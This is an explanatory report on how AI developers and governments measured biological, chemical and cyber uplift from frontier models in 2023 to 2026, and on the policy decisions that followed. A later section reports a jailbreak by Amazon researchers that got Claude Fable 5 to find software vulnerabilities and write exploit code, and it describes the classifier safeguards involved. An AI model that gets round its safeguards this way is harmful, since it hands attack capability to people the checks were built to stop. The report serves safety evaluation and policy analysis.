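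Anthropic's rules reversed the usual burden of proof. The company's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that stronger protections are mandatory if a model reaches the threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Most of its tests were therefore "rule-out" tests, meant to show that a model is safely below the threshold. If a model scores too high on them, Anthropic has to add the protections even though it has not shown that the model is dangerous.

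In the most direct test, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The uplift, meaning a group's score divided by the control group's, was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

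Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but the small number of participants made the ratio imprecise. The control group's average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and if its true average had been 20%, the same score for Opus 4 would have given an uplift of 3.15 times. Anthropic judged the result too close to the 2.8 limit to rule the danger out. The trial could not have shown an uplift of 5 times, because even a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's average. Anthropic also set an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.

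Other results were mixed:

- In two long virology tasks, where below 50% counted as reassuring and above 80% as alarming, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. These figures credit the model with its best result in five attempts.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17. The warning line was 27, and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.
- Deloitte's specialists found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.
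- Every participant in the planning trial, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error.

Anthropic presented the planning trial as an update to RAND's result. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes the change to much better models. That probably explains much of the change, but the trials also differed in other ways.

| Trial | Participants | Time allowed | Safeguards on? | Result |
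|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams of three | Seven weeks | Yes | 3.52 out of 9 without AI, 3.30 with it |
| OpenAI, experts | 50 | Five hours | No | 0.88 out of 10 higher with AI |
| OpenAI, students | 50 | Five hours | Yes | 0.25 out of 10 higher with AI |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of eight to ten | Two days | No | 25% without AI, 63% with it |

Under Deloitte's updated grading scheme, the uplift from the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 times, lower than from either of the newer models, which is a better sign of progress. The trials behind these three figures had the same basic design.

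The new protections included filters that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time, wider monitoring for misuse, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Caution was relatively easy because the protections covered a narrow range of weapons-related work, so most biologists would seldom notice them. Anthropic had also started preparing them before it knew that any model needed them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company reserved the right to relax them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

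The decision covered four kinds of weapon, but nearly all the published evidence concerned biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which has evaluated Anthropic's models since February 2024 and gives the company only high-level results.

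### OpenAI's "High" rating and later models

OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later. ChatGPT Agent, released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the system "High" for biology and chemistry under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous abilities. OpenAI defined that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this and was applying the rating as a precaution.

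OpenAI's capability tests used methods meant to draw out as much of the model's ability as possible, including testing a version trained not to refuse, and OpenAI described the results as a lower bound on what the model could do. Web access made high scores harder to interpret, since the system could look answers up. Outside testers also probed the safeguards against biological misuse.

Test scores alone don't explain why ChatGPT Agent received the "High" rating when it did. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, the system performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released earlier without that rating. But the company's safety argument had changed. OpenAI could previously argue that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous. With ChatGPT Agent, it argued for the first time that safeguards made the system safe, so a failure of those safeguards would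 matter much more. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the safeguards.

OpenAI soon gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating on the same grounds. By late 2026 the company's highest rating was for cyber skills. It had not rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for cyber in July 2025, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, describes the model as the company's first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which is above "High".

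Strong biological knowledge has spread to open-weight models. In November 2026 the US developer Reflection AI introduced its first open-weight model, Beam. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places it among the highest scorers on the text-only part of the virology test. The company tested Beam separately for biological and chemical weapons risks, and reports that it refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests of all kinds. But anyone can retrain a downloaded copy, so the approach Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2025 offers much less protection for open-weight models.

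### The dispute over the evidence

Critics of these decisions doubt that good answers amount to practical help. According to DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected in 2023 that the laboratory work is the hard part. The historical record gives this some support. Mouton and colleagues cite a database covering 50 years of terrorism, in which only 36 of 209,706 attacks used a biological weapon and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI, and that the effect of AI depends on the scenario.

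By contrast, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon and that existing benchmarks do not measure this properly. Anthropic also questions how much hands-on skill matters, because novices in a 2024 laboratory pilot did surprisingly well with or without its model. But the pilot had only eight participants and tested fairly basic procedures, so it supports few firm conclusions. Larger trials were needed, and Anthropic and other developers were helping to fund one.

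A separate objection is that the companies control the process. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical essay from the week of the ASL-3 decision, points out that no binding US rules covered frontier AI and that the developers' plans were voluntary. Companies could therefore change the thresholds they had set. Outsiders did take part in the testing. Deloitte graded Anthropic's trial, SecureBio wrote several of its tests, and government institutes tested models before release. But Anthropic chose the lines of 2.8 and 5 times, decided what counted as "sufficiently close", and kept some thresholds and results secret because they were sensitive. It shared the full assessment with its outside testers, who could challenge it, but not with the public.

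In May and July 2025 the companies used this discretion to be stricter than their evidence required. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, praised OpenAI for rating the system "High" without definitive evidence. The same discretion would let a company under commercial pressure interpret a borderline result less strictly.

The case for acting before there is proof is that a catastrophe would do far more harm than the safeguards. Safeguards are worth having if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that they prevent a catastrophe, *L* is the loss it would cause and *C* is the burden the safeguards impose. A pandemic would make *L* enormous, while narrow filters keep *C* fairly low, so even a small *p* can justify them. Proof might also come only from an actual attack. This argument works well for filters on a company's own product. It is weaker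 for expensive or sweeping measures, such as a ban on publishing model weights, where *C* includes lost research and a government would need a better estimate of *p* than the tests of 2022 to 2025 provided.

### What governments did with the findings

The US government acted before the results of the two trials were reported. According to Mouton and colleagues, the executive order President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 required developers of the most advanced models to test whether the models could help produce biological or nuclear weapons and to report the results to the government. Casagrande had already given his White House briefing, but the public record does not show how much the briefing influenced the order.

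The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to study how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The department's April 2024 report, *Reducing the Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Threats*, warned that AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every skill level, and that gaps in existing biological and chemical security rules could make the problem worse. Its warnings went further than the two trials alone would justify, but they also covered future models, which the trials could not test. The department recommended working with developers on evaluations, safeguards and the release of models, though the report could not make any of this mandatory.

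*AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government lab, began in July 2024 to test how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, so the federal duty to report test results ended before the virology test and the two companies' decisions. Developers continued to share results voluntarily. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a role in evaluating biological risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* supported this role and urged CAISI to concentrate on pandemic-level threats, because dozens of separate biological tests would be costly to sustain.

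In July 2026 the White House issued a new policy on high-risk life sciences research, which dealt with AI only in part. According to a passage quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern".

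Measures outside AI policy stalled as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the administration had delayed replacing several Biden-era biosecurity directives and had cast doubt on a 2024 policy to make companies screen buyers of synthetic genetic material. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had expected such screening, together with one other measure, to offset most of the added risk from AI. Former officials told the newspaper that the White House biosecurity team had shrunk rapidly after Trump returned to office, and three recalled periods when nobody there worked solely on biosecurity.

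## Laboratory trials and the measurement of uplift, 2025 to 2026

Participants in the trials of 2024 and early 2025 wrote answers and plans but were not tested on whether they could carry them out. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site put novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. Those with AI models did no better at the main task than those with only the internet. Yet in a study of novices who worked entirely on computers, with models of the same generation, the gain was about fourfold. The conclusions an official can draw about weapons risk depend on why these results differ and how much of each is due to chance.

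### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model, so that differences in skill and persistence tend to even out between the groups. The comparison group has ordinary internet access, because an attacker without AI would have it too. NAAIMES (2026), the international testing network, calls this the "status quo". Both groups work on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and the researchers write down beforehand what will count as success. Otherwise they could report whichever measure showed the largest effect.

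Let *p*₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model and *p*₀ the share who succeed without it. Researchers express uplift in two ways:

difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀

A rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both double it, a ratio of 2, but the first adds one successful person per hundred and the second adds forty. An official estimating how many more people could do something dangerous needs the difference between the two rates, or the ratio together with the starting rate.

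Suppose 100 people try a hard laboratory task with a model and 100 others try it without. Ten succeed with the model and five without it, so the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 2. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit such a result reasonably well. To get one for the ratio, statisticians commonly take its natural logarithm and add or subtract

1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₀)

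where *a* and *b* are the numbers of successes with and without the model, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sizes of the groups. Here the square root is √(1/10 − 1/100 + 1/5 − 1/100), or about 0.53, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.71 to 5.6. For the difference it runs from −2.3 to +12.3 points. The apparent doubling could come from a model that makes people somewhat less successful, or from one that makes them five times as successful.

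The interval is so wide because few people succeeded. If 80 people had succeeded with the model and 40 without it, the ratio would again be 2, but its interval would be only 1.5 to 2.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 435 people in each group, and few could afford to keep that many novices in a laboratory for weeks.

### The Active Site trial

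*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

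Participants spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out how to do each task and choose the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core series, and the researchers preregistered completion of all three as the main measure of success. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

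Four people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Access to models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without them, or had any effect in between.

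Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Fair criteria are hard to set for a task that novices have hardly ever tried, and the team had to change some of the criteria it had fixed in advance. On the second day it added an easier intermediate mark for the first task, because few people were passing, and after the trial it lowered the success mark for producing the virus. It made the second change before learning who was in which group, so that change is unlikely to have favoured either.

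The group with models did slightly better on most other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. The gap among these attendees is statistically significant, but leaving out the dropouts weakens the protection that random assignment gives. The group with models also did better at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks. In an analysis added after the main results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

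Active Site's plain summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, expresses "some confidence" that there was no large effect. That seems right if "large" means severalfold, but the trial is much weaker evidence that mid-2025 models gave no help at all. The trial was still a considerable advance on the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). The pilot had at most ten participants, all Los Alamos staff who had never worked in a laboratory, and compared those who had an AI reasoning model with those who had only the internet.

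### Why novices gained more at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 biology novices worked on eight sets of problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, led the study. Ten people without a technical background alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had technical training, and each worked either with or without models, usually on a single task that could last up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. For four of the sets, the researchers also had scores from experts who had used the internet but no AI, and the novices with models beat the experts on three.

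| Setting | People | Measure | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 153 | Completed all three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Laboratory | 153 | Success at a typical task, combined estimate | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Computer | 57 | Accuracy on eight sets of problems | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

A fourfold gain from a low starting point can leave people with little competence. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog review, accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them, so most answers were still wrong. (The rounded rates give a ratio of about 3.4, so the published ratio presumably includes a statistical adjustment.) The study had other weaknesses. A few participants found questions from two of the public tests online, and some had worked on evaluating language models, which probably made them better at using one than a typical novice.

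The type of task is a likely reason for the gap between the two studies. Newer models cannot explain it, because both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, so a novice in that study could have done well by passing on the model's answer. In a laboratory, the novice still has to recognise the right equipment, keep samples clean and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to one. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

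The models also made mistakes. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the conversations from the Active Site trial. The models of mid-2025 had often given incorrect advice, including wrong choices of material and method, while models from 2026 were more accurate. These errors were therefore part of what held novices back in 2025, and developers have since reduced them. A new laboratory trial would be needed to find out whether novices with better advice would finish the work.

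Some biologists doubt that practical inexperience was ever much of a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that security professionals risk relying too much on novices' lack of skill. The Active Site results partly support this. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without AI. The trial also provides evidence against the argument, since about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence even though they were given the laboratory, the materials and some of the planning.

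UK AISI's results are more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. The institute checked feasibility in a laboratory. The institute's internal studies also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models help more with troubleshooting than PhD-level experts do. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also uses PhD-level experts as the baseline in its tests of protocol writing.

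These findings do not necessarily contradict Active Site's. Writing a protocol is closer to the tasks in the computer study than to weeks of work at a bench, and "novices can succeed" can be true even if most of them fail. A ratio of five could also mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, which would call for very different responses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out the physical work and recover from failure.

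### Trials behind release decisions

Written plans are still the quickest to test, and developers continue to use them when deciding whether to release a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest such trials, conducted at Amazon. The researchers recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science and assigned each to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. In each field, one group planned with an unreleased model, another used only the internet, and a third used the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI marked each plan four to six times.

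Amazon's team defined "material uplift" in advance. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new and revised plans by at least 10% of the scale, and both improvements had to be statistically significant. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, tested again, and found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

The share of the model's instruction that experts rated as equal to an expert's ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Yet neither field showed material uplift, so good instruction did not reliably lead to better plans. In chemistry, the model improved the non-scientific side of revised plans, but not enough to count as material uplift. Amazon's rule also makes false alarms rare but misses some real effects. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the radiological result rests on experts' opinions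 of what would have worked.

Reflection AI instead compared its open-weight model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3. In a small planning trial, it gave novices one model or the other and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The company cited this result, along with other tests, in concluding that releasing Beam would add an "immaterial" amount to what people could already do with open models.

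The comparison is reasonable in principle, but a small trial that finds no difference is poor evidence that there is none, as the invented example above shows. To show that two models are about equal, researchers need to state beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate and recruit enough people to rule out a larger one. Comparing each model only with the latest open model can also miss increases that build up over time. If each new open model helped novices 20% more than the last, every release might look harmless, but four of them would double the help (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Governments therefore need a fixed comparison with the internet alone as well as the comparison with the latest open model.

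### The DualChem benchmark and the NIST draft on uplift

Chemistry has had far less attention than biology, and CAISSI chose it for the first benchmark from its partnership with Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the benchmark, DualChem, which appeared in October 2026. Experts selected its 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making chemicals, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Most are realistic questions whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses, whereas earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

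Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' judgements of which questions were risky often differed from the experts', and models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. This is useful evidence about safeguards because it suggests that identifying a risk does little to change how a model responds.

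Scale describes DualChem as a way to study how much uplift a novice could get, but a set of questions measures uplift only indirectly. In biology, one generation of models outscored virologists on written questions but gave novices no measurable advantage in Active Site's core sequence. Chemistry would need its own trials with people before officials could convert a score of 67% into an estimate of risk.

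The US government has started work on a common method for uplift trials. On 24 November 2026 CAISSI asked for comments on an initial public draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026, SP 2400-801). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the centre adopted in its new name. NIST will accept comments until 22 February 2027, so the United States will have no settled guidance before then. NIST's earlier draft, on automated benchmarks, could not serve this purpose. NIST warned in that draft that automated tests work less well when people are part of what evaluators want to measure (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

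Researchers have already identified many of the problems a common method would have to solve. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. Models change during a trial, the internet baseline changes as search engines add AI, and participants get better at using chatbots from one year to the next. The practitioners' solutions include shared libraries of standard tasks and records of the exact model and task versions each study used. Such standards would also be useful outside biology. In May 2026 RAND published a study for UK AISI, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, that applied the uplift method to people with less than expert skill in computer attacks.

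### Which decisions the trials can support

Uplift trials are most useful for decisions that would be sensible across the whole range of plausible results. For example, an official can favour screening orders for synthetic DNA without knowing whether the true ratio is 0.8 or 2.6. Screening is a fairly cheap precaution even if novices remain poor at laboratory work, and control over materials becomes more important if AI makes them better at it. However, the Active Site trial cannot show how well screening would work, because participants received their materials and did not have to order them.

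By November 2026 the US government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts had given them "tempered praise", according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. For months beforehand, the administration had cast doubt on the previous screening policy.

Screening is one part of the strategy that RAND (2026) published in August, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. The strategy focuses on disasters at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic and proposes nine measures that together would make an attack harder at every stage. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the layers include restricting access, screening weapon precursors, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response. The strategy uses several layers because an attacker might get past any one of them. If three independent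 layers each stopped half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight would succeed. Real layers are less independent, since an insider with authorised access can avoid several at once.

Steph Guerra of RAND, who previously built up NIST's capacity to test models for national security risks, divides the biological risks from AI into three kinds: AI could help someone acquire a biological weapon, get around controls on materials, or design an agent that does not exist in nature. The trials with novices measure only the first. A government that based its whole biosecurity policy on these trials would have no evidence about the other two.

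The case for limiting access to a model depends much more on the exact size of the uplift, because limits burden every legitimate user. A ratio of 5 might justify them, but a ratio near 1 hardly would. Forecasters estimated for the Forecasting Research Institute that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The risk presumably rises less than the uplift because novices are only one source of outbreaks and laboratory work is only one step. Officials can use such an estimate to decide in advance what result would trigger a restriction, as Amazon did for its own release. The actual trial was large enough to show that a fivefold effect from mid-2025 models was unlikely.

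A trial with novices gives much less evidence of how much a model would help a state weapons programme. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a state may gain less in relative terms because it is already highly capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more when it has specialists, secret data and advanced equipment. Decisions on export controls aimed at states therefore need trials with experts, or at least tests of the tasks on which experts still get stuck.

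The age of the tested models limits all of these uses. When Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, Claude Opus 4 was nine months old, and participants had had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks of the trial. The computer study included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was a year old when the study appeared. The analysis that traced many of the laboratory failures to bad advice came out almost a year and a half after Opus 4's release, when newer models gave better advice.

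Quicker tests can help keep an old trial useful. Researchers can put the same questions to a new model and to the models used in the trial. If the new model is much more accurate on the steps where novices failed, that would be a reason to repeat the trial, or to tighten safeguards before the new results are in. The questions have to be hard enough to show differences between models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many existing benchmarks no longer do this, and that recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

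In the second half of 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Its budget could afford a repeat of a trial like Active Site's for each new generation of models, with several times as many participants.

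## Cyber tests and government action on AI models, April to December 2026

Tests of hacking skill can be much more realistic than the harmless stand-ins used in biology tests. Testers build a computer network, tell a model to break in, and record how far it gets. In April 2026, such tests showed a large jump in ability. Two months later, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two newer models worldwide. A report about one model's safeguards prompted the order, and no formal government test behind the order is public.

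### Claude Mythos Preview, April and May

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an intruder could exploit) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, which *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives as one reason the company held it back.

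Anthropic limited access to the model to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair software flaws before models with similar skills became common. The company also discussed the model's abilities with US officials, but it chose this first restriction itself.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, which require it to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to reach the end of The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated network, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model,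 Claude Opus 4.6.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them. However, the test may have understated the model's ability, because its performance was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview failed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

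In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, but chance could explain the increase. If both versions succeeded about half the time, their scores would differ by at least three in roughly a quarter of such comparisons.

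UK AISI had meanwhile shortened its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. This revision raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8) to almost sixfold (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster estimate.

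### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a later release than April's Mythos Preview, though some accounts confuse the two. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two June products use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

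Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the jailbreak, according to Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, a collection of press reports.

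Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this claim and Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request and describes the government's evidence as only verbal.

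Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

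Daily talks followed, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were now good enough for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

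The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 became available again only to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic and the government continued to discuss wider access. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised to notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks and to give it earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also offered computing power for government testers' research and staff to work alongside them. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to cooperate on standards and releases,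 but gave no details.

### The evidence behind the order

The Commerce Department acted ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified cyber testing. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that this testing could not have started by then. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and the names of those who had prepared them. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asks whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

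Before Fable 5's release, however, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic says that CAISI has tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and considers them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is describing CAISI's view accurately, that view is hard to reconcile with an emergency, though safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious gap.

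Anthropic also tested whether the jailbreak had given users anything new. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the one exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is the most useful published evidence on the order, but Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. The danger of a jailbreak depends on what else it unlocks, which outsiders cannot check without Amazon's report.

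The industry had no common scale for judging the seriousness of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
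- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first two. With a scale like this, officials and the company could at least have argued about the same questions in June.

### Whether using a model online is an export

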